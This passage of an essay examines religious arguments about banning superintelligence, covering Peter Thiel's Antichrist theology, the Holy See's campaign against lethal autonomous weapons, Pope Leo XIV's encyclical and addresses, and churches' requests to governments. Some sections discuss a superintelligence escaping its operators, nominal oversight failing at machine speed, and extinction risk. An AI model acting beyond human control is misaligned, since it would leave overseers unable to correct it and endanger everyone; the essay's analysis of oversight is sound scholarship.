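Religious transhumanists reply that God usually gives gifts through ordinary means. Christians thank him for their daily bread even though a baker made it, and on this view they could also thank him for a longer life made possible by a laboratory. The Mormon group's word "ordained" implies the same view. The Christian association adds that technology will make people "more human" only when they combine it with following Christ, so its members deny that machines alone can save anyone.

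They can also point out that Christians hope to live for ever, so if a life without death is inhuman, the saints in heaven are inhuman too. Leo could answer that the saints have died and that God has changed them, whereas a pill would only extend the life people already have. That distinguishes the pill from heaven, but it is not an objection to the pill. Catholics accept kidney dialysis, which puts off death without bringing anyone closer to God. The contrast with grace gives them a reason not to expect salvation from a superintelligence, but they could accept that reason whether or not they wanted one built.

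### Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant, offers a religious argument against stopping AI that doesn't depend on AI being good. He thinks a world authority able to stop dangerous technology would be worse than the technology. He made the case in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 and in Rome in March 2026, and in two essays he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the magazine *First Things*. *Voyages to the End of the World* appeared in the November 2025 issue, according to First Things' *Where Is the Antichrist?*, and *The Pope and the Antichrist* followed in July 2026.

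Many Christians have expected a deceiver called the Antichrist to rule the world shortly before Christ returns. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview, Thiel described him as someone who seeks to dominate the world, and suggested Nero and Napoleon as early examples of the type. According to Au-Yeung's (2025) Wall Street Journal summary of the San Francisco lectures, Thiel accepts that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI weapons could threaten human survival. He expects frightened people to accept a one-world government that promises "peace and safety". In Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, people use those words just before sudden destruction comes.

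*EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the economic argument that people fight over a fixed stock of resources when there is no growth, and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future, so we should accept more risk from it. Thiel told his audience that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason (2025). He named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns to halt AI development, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Some evangelicals are sympathetic. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* introduces his view as a warning about "a global elite that promises to protect us".

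Thiel's worry is most serious when the ban is permanent. Inspectors could enforce a ban today by watching a limited number of large data centres. As chips and programs improved, people might be able to build a superintelligence with less and less equipment, and inspectors might end up having to search private homes. A twenty-year ban would need much less surveillance than a permanent one.

Still, countries can forbid something together without founding a world state. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, who govern nobody, have visited factories since 1997, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile was gone. Thiel could reply that Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined, and that a single violation matters far more with superintelligence. That is a reasonable reply, but showing that a weak treaty might fail doesn't show that a strong one would enslave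 the world.

Superintelligence could also turn its owner into the world tyrant Thiel fears. *Reason* reports that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the surveillance technology of Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded. A Christian who fears such a tyrant therefore has to weigh the risk that building superintelligence would produce one against the risk that restricting it would.

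Thiel's complaints about Leo are hard to reconcile with this fear. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports for CNN that Thiel accused the pope at a Colorado festival of inadvertently serving as a Chinese communist agent. According to CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV*, his reason was that the encyclical influences the West but not China, and so slows only one side in the race. In Berlin in September, he called Leo "a useful idiot", according to Hale (2026), in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*. Hale's newsletter supports the pope, but Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*, confirms the substance, quoting Thiel as saying that China's Communist Party "is not going to listen to the pope". If China ignores the rules, there is no world authority, so Leo's proposal can't be both useless and tyrannical.

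Leo answered the argument about the race in a speech on 30 October 2026. *Letters from Leo* quotes him as saying that people who see AI "merely as a race to be won" risk forgetting those left behind. He also asked for international institutions with independent oversight, so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

Thiel has a large financial interest in the question. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, lists him as an early backer of dozens of AI companies and says that Palantir's government contracts depend on minimal oversight. Lichtenberg complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his premises more carefully, but it doesn't make his argument false, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere.

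### The theologians' answers

The Catholic universities initially associated with Thiel's lectures in Rome later denied any official involvement, the National Catholic Reporter noted, citing the Associated Press. Paolo Benanti compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*.

Several critics think Thiel misuses his sources. Thiel studied under the French thinker René Girard, who held that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Thiel is also interested in the *katechon*, the mysterious restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds back the lawless one. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* objects that Girard read the Bible as exposing sacred violence, so his work can't justify a power that restrains evil by force.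 A follower of Girard might add that the people Thiel calls "legionnaires" could easily be made scapegoats. The theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says Thiel is wrong to claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist.

The July essay relies heavily on Benedict XVI, who Thiel says secretly believed he was living in the end times. Thiel suggests that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a Swiss priest who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI's Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* points out that Benedict received Küng for four hours in 2005 and praised his work on that ethic. Benedict may have been polite to Küng while distrusting him, but his silence is not enough evidence for Thiel's claims about his secret beliefs. The Appia Institute (2026) also concludes that Thiel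 misunderstands Benedict.

Thiel's favourite literary source is a tale that Solovyov published in 1900. Its Antichrist is a brilliant humanitarian who becomes ruler of the world and brings peace. That fits Thiel's theory well, but this Antichrist doesn't oppose technology. His chief helper is a magician called Apollonius, who has mastered the latest Western science and can call down fire from the sky. The Antichrist summons the Christian churches to a council and offers each of them what it has always wanted, and most of the delegates accept. Then Elder John, who leads the remaining Orthodox, asks him to confess his faith in Christ, and he can't answer. Solovyov's Christians recognise the Antichrist by this silence, and they never discuss his policy on technology.

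## The Holy See's campaign against autonomous weapons as a model

Thiel fears a world authority strong enough to stop a dangerous technology. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Vatican diplomats have sought a ban for more than a decade, have no such authority. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states, including the Holy See, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban.

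A lethal autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon does not have to use AI. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if the pilot picks the target.

### From five states to 163

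When governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, only Cuba, Pakistan, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican backed a ban, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. In 2018 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič urged a UN conference to act before the weapons became part of ordinary warfare (The Catholic Herald, 2025). In 2021 the United States, Britain and Russia were still resisting new rules, and a Vatican diplomat told the next conference that the Holy See was disappointed, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021).

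Francis told the G7 leaders at their June 2024 summit that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Antiqua et Nova* repeated his words seven months later. It also says that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war, and it takes seriously some researchers' fear that such technology could threaten the survival of humanity. Leo XIV has continued the campaign. In his address of 30 October 2026, he urged the states about to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as Letters from Leo reported.

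Most governments now agree with him, at least on paper. In the UN General Assembly, where the Holy See is an observer without a vote, 152 countries supported a resolution on these weapons in 2023, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the next result as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). (That vote was in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with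 disarmament.)

The Geneva conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 showed how little such majorities can do. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The delegates settled for two more years in which experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

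The Holy See had asked for much more. In a position paper for the conference, summarised in RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, its diplomats called for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and for a clear prohibition of systems that select human beings as targets or can be expected to kill bystanders. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, had earlier called for a moratorium "pending the conclusion of negotiations", according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Unlike the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, this moratorium would end when a permanent ban replaced it.

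### Why no machine may decide to kill

Leo XIV gives the argument for the permanent ban in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the American bishops quote in the USCCB's *Magnifica humanitas and warfare age AI*. With its unstated assumptions added, the argument is as follows.

1. A decision to kill someone requires moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person.
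3. Machines have none of these, and can only calculate.
4. Nobody may entrust a lethal or otherwise irreversible decision to something that can't judge it morally.
5. Therefore nobody may entrust such a decision to a machine.

According to Watkins (2024), in *Holy See*, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, explained the third premise by distinguishing a choice from a decision. A machine can use an algorithm to choose an option, but a person who decides also weighs values and duties. He added that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", could replicate this, so he evidently does not expect engineering progress to change the conclusion.

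George Orwell described such a decision after fighting in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he didn't fire, because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The laws of war would have let him shoot, and a weapon built to obey them perfectly would have killed the man.

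The objection is intrinsic, because it would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. In their November paper, the Vatican's diplomats say that a weapon must comply with the laws of war, but that compliance doesn't settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. In ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a writer on the Red Cross's blog similarly complains that talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding. The diplomats also argue from consequences. They warn that hackers, biased data or a clash between two sides' algorithms could set off a rapid escalation, and Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for conflict. Better engineering might deal with the hackers and the biased data, but it would not answer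 the objection in paragraph 198.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do, since they don't panic or take revenge. If he is right, some civilians will die because of a ban, and defenders of the Holy See's position have to accept that. But there may be fewer such deaths than it seems, because an army could use the same sensors to warn a soldier that he is aiming at a child. The soldier would then have the machine's accuracy and still make the decision himself. This works less well when the enemy is jamming the radio link to a remotely operated weapon, which is when generals most want autonomy.

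Taken literally, the fourth premise also counts against some machines that Catholics accept. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock with no doctor present, and a mistake could kill the patient. One can answer that the doctor and patient made the decision when they agreed to the implant, and that the device only carries it out. A commander could say the same about a weapon he has programmed to attack a certain kind of target. But the doctor knows whose heart it is, while the commander doesn't know who will die. He has decided that some people may be killed without recognising any of them as a person, although the second premise requires him to.

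### What the ban would leave lawful

The Holy See wants to forbid people to delegate a certain kind of decision, whereas superintelligence is a level of ability. The ban would therefore cover a machine gun wired to a heat sensor, which is a very simple device. It would not cover a superintelligence that designed antibiotics for chemists to test, because that system would kill nobody and decide nothing irreversible.

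The Geneva convention already contains a rule of this type. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but eye surgeons still use lasers. The Vatican's diplomats want something similar for AI, since their November paper approves of using it to protect civilians, give early warning and check that states keep arms agreements. When Leo XIV (2026) presented the encyclical, he called for AI to be "disarmed" and compared it with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone.

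Leo's phrase "or otherwise irreversible" extends the rule beyond war. He presumably means grave decisions that nobody can put right, since trivial acts such as sending a letter are also irreversible. Elsewhere in the encyclical, in a passage that National Herald's *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* reprints, he worries about handing decisions on jobs, credit and public services entirely to automated systems. Most of those decisions can be reversed, as when a bank reconsiders a refused loan, so they would need safeguards rather than an absolute rule. The rule would cover releasing an engineered organism into the wild, however well a superintelligence understood the ecology.

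Applied to superintelligence, Leo's argument therefore extends Rabbi Nevins's rule about life and death to other irreversible decisions. Like that rule, it would limit what the machine may decide but would not forbid building it.

### If nobody could keep up with it

The conclusion would be different if running a superintelligence always meant letting it make irreversible decisions. Any use of it would then be wrong, and building it would be hard to defend, as with Aquinas's idol-makers.

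Speed is the best reason to think this might be so. Suppose two hostile countries each rely on a superintelligence to defend their power grids, and an attack takes a few seconds. If the operators insist on approving each response, hospitals will lose power before they have read the first message, but if they approve everything in advance, they leave the decisions to the machine. The Vatican's diplomats foresaw this problem with weapons. They say that speed must not be the supreme criterion, and that nominal supervision is not real control when operations move too fast for anyone to intervene.

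In war, the pressure to delegate decisions to a superintelligence comes from the enemy and not from the machine. The same superintelligence could work on malaria in a country at peace, where it could wait a month for a committee to read its proposals. The claim that nobody could run one under human control is therefore true of some uses and false of others, unless the machine would act without waiting.

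A superintelligence that escaped its operators would make irreversible decisions that nobody had delegated to it. Its builders would be guilty of recklessness, as would engineers who made one by accident after being warned, but recklessness supports only a conditional prohibition. The Holy See's work on weapons would help define the condition. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a consensus that superintelligence can be built "controllably" but doesn't define the word. The Holy See's diplomats in Geneva have explained what control requires. The people in charge must understand the system's limits and have a real opportunity to refuse what it recommends, even when communications are poor. The system must keep logs, and the people who design, train, authorise and use it must answer for the result.

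### An adviser nobody can check

The Holy See's objection could apply even to a superintelligence that only gave advice. The people it advised might end up approving whatever it recommended, like a doctor who never overrules her hospital's machine, and by the Holy See's standard that would not be control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza had spent about twenty seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target. The Israeli army disputed the account, but if it was accurate, the officers decided almost nothing even though the system only gave advice.

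Vatican diplomats have applied this standard to decisions about nuclear weapons. In Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat warns against AI in nuclear weapons systems* (2026), Monsignor Robert Murphy says that bringing AI into these decisions leaves less time to deliberate and can hide the basis of an assessment, even though people would still have to judge. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a false alarm. He had only minutes, but he understood the warning and could compare it with what he knew about war. An officer would probably not have dared to overrule the same warning from a machine that had always been right and whose reasoning he couldn't follow.

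The exemption should depend on whether people can check the advice. Inspectors can check a superintelligence's claim that a country is hiding missiles in a certain forest. But if it predicts that a country will attack on Thursday unless its neighbour strikes first, nobody can check in time, and a president who acts on the warning has let the machine decide. Checking is often much easier than discovering, so an advisory superintelligence could do a great deal of science without breaching Leo's rule, though it could do very little in a war.

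### The nuclear ban treaty

The Holy See has also supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose first article commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess or use such weapons. The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 20 September 2017, and it came into force in 2021. The ban is permanent in its terms, but it does not cover peaceful nuclear energy, and a member may withdraw from the treaty on twelve months' notice.

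The Church took decades to condemn the possession of nuclear weapons. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that nuclear deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. Francis said at Hiroshima in 2019 that possessing the weapons was immoral. News Ghana's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Delegating Military Decisions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that Leo calls deterrence irrational. The popes had tolerated the weapons on the condition that disarmament would follow, but disarmament had stalled. A Catholic who expects the Church to condemn superintelligence outright can cite this change as a precedent. However, the change took 37 years, and the popes had already seen the effects of nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

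None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and Leo admits in paragraph 194 of the encyclical that without them the treaty may remain symbolic. Its supporters answer that a treaty can make a weapon shameful even for countries outside it. The 1997 convention against landmines had some success of this kind, since the trade in mines shrank although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But the shame weakens when countries feel threatened, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the convention because they fear Russia.

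A country's refusal to sign would weaken a superintelligence ban more than it weakens either of these treaties. A country that gives up landmines prevents some injuries even if its neighbours keep theirs, but a single laboratory in a country outside the ban could build a superintelligence that affected everyone. The votes of 163 governments would therefore matter less than the consent of the few whose companies could build one. Those few include the United States, which voted in October 2026 against even negotiating about autonomous weapons.

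## What religious bodies have asked governments to do

The Holy See wants a permanent ban on autonomous weapons. Popes have asked governments for a treaty on AI as a whole, for institutions to supervise the technology and sometimes for a slower pace. Some groups of believers have gone further and asked for a conditional ban on superintelligence, and one of these requests came from a meeting at the Vatican. No major religious body appears to have asked any government to renounce superintelligence permanently.

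### Francis's treaty

Every year the pope sends a message to heads of state, as well as to Catholics, for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. Francis devoted the 2024 message to AI and urged governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" to regulate its development and use. Such a treaty would go further than the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had agreed five weeks before he signed the message, and which described the dangers of advanced AI but obliged nobody to act. Francis added that the rules should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, which presupposes that people will go on developing AI.

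The Council of Europe opened a similar treaty for signature in September 2024, which the Holy See had helped negotiate. Governments that join promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses of AI conflict with these so seriously that they need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty leaves out national defence, which Francis would not have wanted, but its approach is otherwise close to his, since governments supervise the technology in general and forbid particular uses.

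The pope also governs Vatican City, whose legislative commission issued rules on AI in December 2024. The rules prohibit systems that discriminate against people or manipulate them, and set up a five-member body to oversee the systems they allow. They don't mention superintelligence, but this proves little, because the Vatican has no laboratories that could build it. They do show that Vatican officials think some uses of AI are morally acceptable.

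In June 2025, a month after his election, Leo XIV sent a message to a conference on AI in Rome, as the Vatican's news service reported (Castellano Lubov, 2025, *Pope Leo*). He welcomed the help AI gives to medical research and scientific discovery, called it "above all else" a tool, and asked for responsible governance. He worried most about how AI might affect children's intellectual and neurological development.

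### An appeal from inside the Vatican

In September 2025 the Vatican hosted a World Meeting on Human Fraternity. A group of participants and supporters, including Paolo Benanti and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, drew up an appeal on AI and presented it to Pope Leo. They wrote that building uncontrollable systems is morally unacceptable and that the law must prohibit it. They also asked that nobody be allowed to develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent. The Future of Life Institute included the same two conditions in its Statement on Superintelligence about six weeks later.

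The prohibition on uncontrollable systems has no end date, but it would not cover a superintelligence that people could control, so the appeal as a whole is for a conditional ban.

The group issued the appeal at the Vatican, but it commits only the people who signed it, so it is not a Vatican call for a ban on superintelligence. Still, an official who thought the idea absurd would probably not have let the group issue it there, and a Catholic who supports a conditional ban can fairly say that the Church's leaders have listened to its advocates.

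### What it means to disarm AI

Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* carries more weight than any other papal request to governments about AI. It calls for robust regulation, as the Associated Press put it, and for developers to work for the common good and not for profit. Paragraphs 5, 106, 107 and 110 discuss regulation, the pace of AI and the need to "disarm" it.

Leo's request for a slower pace concerns the adoption of AI, not its development. If a school waited five years before giving its pupils chatbots, it would slow adoption, but a company could still train a superintelligence in that time without selling it to any school. Slower adoption may slow development somewhat, since companies fund research partly from sales, but a government could grant Leo's request in full without restricting AI laboratories.

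"Disarm" sounds more drastic. When Leo presented the encyclical, he admitted that the word was strong and said it was "deliberately chosen", according to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*. He evidently means more than taking AI out of weapons, since Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* connects the word with inequality, weaker human relationships and the concentration of power, as well as with peace.

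People disagree about what else Leo means by disarmament, because disarming something can leave it in existence, as with a soldier, or destroy it, as with a warhead. His own comparison was with nuclear energy, which he wants to serve everyone, and that suggests the first meaning. But an opponent of superintelligence can reply that nuclear disarmament has always meant getting rid of the bombs while keeping the reactors, and that a machine that might kill everybody belongs with the bombs. This is a reasonable use of Leo's metaphor, but it goes beyond what he has asked governments to do, and it would apply only while the machine was that dangerous.

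### Not in panic mode

Public argument about pausing AI grew much louder in September 2026. Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an article in the Jesuit magazine *America*, that Leo had been talking about a pause long before then. A pause is temporary, so even a pope who demanded one would be asking for less than permanent renunciation.

On 28 September, journalists on the flight home from France asked Pope Leo about the danger of an AI catastrophe. He said he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). In these remarks he rejected doing nothing, but he did not endorse or rule out any other policy.

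TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* quotes other remarks, in Italian, in which Leo wondered whether people will be able to control these machines in future, and whether humanity might fall victim to its own inventions. He recommended an ethics to accompany their use, and complained that the machines are in the hands of large companies that states struggle to control. If people may lose control of the machines altogether, an ethics for using them will not help much, because using a machine well depends on being able to control it. Leo may think that states need to regain control of the companies first, which would be sensible.

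### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo had an ideal opportunity to ask for a ban when he spoke to a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised with the Future of Life Institute. Before he spoke, Stuart Russell told the meeting that the developers themselves admit there is a large probability that everyone on earth will die if they succeed in making superhuman machines, according to 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова за диалог между науката и етиката*. Max Tegmark, the institute's chairman, also spoke before Leo and asked the Vatican for strong moral leadership.

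Leo replied with five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists.

1. The future of AI is not predetermined.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions.
4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
5. The ethical principles are mostly known already, and what the world lacks is institutions able to put them into practice.

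None of these is a call to ban superintelligence, though the first would help anyone who wanted a ban. If the future is open, people can choose not to build superintelligence. The common objection that a ban is pointless because somebody will build it anyway therefore rests on a prediction that their choices could prove false.

Leo rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood because he thinks this would leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". For example, a family whose son had died after months of talking to a chatbot would want to know who was responsible, and the company could easily avoid responsibility by blaming a legally independent machine. Leo therefore wants a permanent legal rule about who is responsible for what a machine does, which would apply to any machine, superintelligent or not.

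Pope Leo's third consideration includes an appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes him as saying that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Requiring oversight is a weaker demand than forbidding people to delegate these decisions at all. For example, a border officer who checks a program's reasons before detaining a traveller is overseeing it, even though the program selected the traveller. Leo also warned that border databases can reduce people to data points, so he presumably expects officers to check carefully.

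The Associated Press reports that he called the fifth, independent institutions with shared standards and remedies for harm, the "most urgent" need. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) presents the address as a forceful plea for worldwide regulation. It also reports that he called unease about AI legitimate and said that people know which direction to take but are not doing enough to move in it.

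Remedies work better for some of these harms than for others. A court can order a bank to reconsider a loan or a government to compensate a man it wrongly detained. It could do nothing for the victims of the catastrophe Russell described, which might leave no survivors. But Leo's institutions would also examine decisions about *developing* AI, and inspectors who can examine a laboratory's plans could also be given the power to stop them. Any ban on superintelligence, permanent or conditional, would need such inspectors. People who want a ban therefore have good reason to support Leo's request, though it would give them only part of what they want.

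Benanti was more specific than the pope. He said people had agreed on the principles for years, and the scientists at the meeting were now asking for binding rules, institutions able to verify compliance, and a specific person accountable for each decision made with a machine's help. Cardinal Michael Czerny, speaking for the AI commission Leo set up in May, said the Vatican wanted to listen to scientists, businesses and policymakers. The commission is unlikely to announce a permanent prohibition while it is still gathering advice.

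### Personal signatures

The best-known religious signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, Benanti and Johnnie Moore, both signed as individuals. More than a year later, Leo has not endorsed the Statement's ban.

Benanti signed the Statement as an individual, so only he could withdraw his signature. By contrast, a diplomat signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons on behalf of the Holy See, and his successors remain bound by it. The Christian and Jewish leaders who drew their red line in Rome in October 2025 acted as individuals, like Benanti, even though several of them run large organisations.

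### The Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is an institutional text and much milder. The Pontifical Academy for Life signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories promise to make AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. They also ask for new forms of regulation, especially for technologies that pose a greater risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

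Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the signatories of the Rome Call in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions did so at Hiroshima in July 2024. It is therefore probably the AI document with the widest religious support, but it does not ask for a ban on building any kind of AI.

The Rome Call is mild partly because companies support it. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence", and did not have to leave the Rome Call to do so. One could see this as proof that the document is useless. A defender would say that because Microsoft signed, the Vatican has the right to remind it of its promises. That right has some value, but less when nobody can enforce the promises, as Benanti, who helped to write the document, now seems to recognise.

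### Anglicans, Orthodox and the World Council of Churches

Justin Welby signed the Rome Call in April 2024, when he was archbishop of Canterbury. The Church of England can also influence the law more directly, since 26 of its bishops sit in the House of Lords. One of them, Steven Croft of Oxford, served on the Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. The committee proposed a code whose last principle is that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. Like Leo's, this is a permanent rule about authority. The committee otherwise wanted Britain to become a leader in AI.

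The World Council of Churches brings together more than 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, but not the Catholic Church, and it cannot give orders to its members. In June 2023, its central committee warned about the unregulated development of AI and called on governments to regulate it. The Council has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

Most Orthodox churches belong to the Council, so its appeal is the closest they have come to a common request on AI. Each church governs itself through its own synod, and the ecumenical patriarch in Constantinople is first in honour among their leaders but can't legislate for the others. Four churches, including the Russian church, stayed away from a council in Crete in 2016 that was meant to include them all. The bishops who attended warned about science and technology in general. They wrote that scientific knowledge doesn't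 motivate people's moral will, and that people who know the dangers carry on as if they didn't. Their warning would make a good opening for an argument against superintelligence.

The table sets these requests beside the main ones from other traditions.

| Body and date | Text | Authority | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative movement's law committee, 2019 | Nevins's responsum | Guides Conservative Jews who accept it | Ban on one use (weapons without human direction) |
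| Pontifical Academy for Life and partners, 2020 | Rome Call | Voluntary promise by the signatories | Regulation |
| World Council of Churches, 2023 | Central committee statement | Advice to member churches | Regulation |
| Southern Baptist Convention, 2023 | Resolution on AI | View of that year's messengers | Regulation |
| Pope Francis, December 2023 | World Day of Peace message | Papal message, below an encyclical | Regulation by binding treaty |
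| Archbishop of Canterbury, 2024 | Signature on the Rome Call | Does not bind Anglicans | Regulation |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2025 | Resolution 258 | Collective opinion, non-binding | Regulation |
| Participants in the Vatican fraternity meeting, September 2025 | Appeal on AI | Commits the signatories | Conditional ban |
| Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome, October 2025 | Joint Statement | Commits the signatories | Conditional ban |
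| Pope Leo XIV, May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Encyclical | Regulation, a slower pace and a ban on one use (weapons) |
| Pope Leo XIV, October 2026 | Address to the AI meeting | Papal speech | Regulation through international institutions, and a ban on one use (weapons) |

The calls for conditional bans all come from groups of individuals. People can sign an appeal the day they receive it because they speak only for themselves, whereas a church has to find wording that its members, officials and lawyers will accept.

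### Why they ask for less than "never"

Religious leaders who see superintelligence as a new Tower of Babel do not demand that people stop building it, partly because the objections they take most seriously are hard to turn into a law against a machine. Pride is one such objection, and an inspector cannot measure it. A government can ban the use of machines to sentence defendants, but that law would regulate courts and leave people free to build the machines.

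Church leaders, like Muslim jurists, also depend on computer scientists for the facts, and computer scientists disagree. Catholic moralists have an old example for such doubts. A hunter sees something move in the bushes and doesn't know whether it is a deer or a man. He must not shoot, even if a deer is more likely, because he would be risking a man's life for venison. By the same reasoning, a laboratory in serious doubt about whether its machine would kill people must not switch it on. The example makes a better case for a ban than any forecast does, because it doesn't depend on settling which computer scientists are right.

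A hunter who is unsure whether he is aiming at a deer or a person must not shoot, but he may once he has seen the antlers. The example therefore supports only a temporary ban on superintelligence. Some doubts are also too small to rule out an action. A woman who drives to work accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and nobody tells her to stay at home. A bishop who used the hunter example would still need computer scientists to help him decide whether the doubt about superintelligence was more like the hunter's or the driver's.

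In Catholic teaching, prudence is the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. Aquinas thought nobody can foresee everything relevant by himself, so a prudent person must be willing to learn from others. Czerny's wish to listen is prudence in this sense. But Aquinas also accepted Aristotle's advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly. Someone who wants more from the Vatican can argue that it has deliberated long enough, since Francis asked for his treaty in 2023 and almost three years later Leo was still complaining that the institutions did not exist.

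Diplomacy, like caution, gives the Holy See a reason not to ask governments to renounce superintelligence. It has relations with more than 180 states, many of which want AI industries of their own, and its diplomats can get a hearing for oversight and accountability from governments that would refuse to discuss renunciation. Diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, because the Holy See joined the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state would join, once the popes had concluded that the weapons were immoral. Its restraint about superintelligence therefore suggests that the popes have not decided whether it is immoral in itself, or do not think it is.

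The Vatican also hopes AI will do a lot of good. In a June 2025 message, Pope Leo XIV mentioned uses of AI that have promoted equality, and in 2024 the Vatican worked with Microsoft on a detailed digital model of St Peter's Basilica that can help people maintain the building. None of this requires superintelligence, so a church could welcome these uses and still ask governments to stop at existing systems. But officials who see AI do useful work, such as finding cracks in a basilica, are less likely to condemn AI development as a whole.

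### Critics on both sides

Some who praise Leo want more from him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke before him at the October meeting, called him "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders", according to Letters from Leo. Tegmark's institute wants a prohibition, but the pope has not yet signed one. The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, goes further than either in *Against the Machine* (2025), which suggests that something spiritually sinister is at work in modern technology. He mostly recommends that people refuse it in their own lives. Believers who share his view may see little use in petitioning governments that they think already serve the machine.

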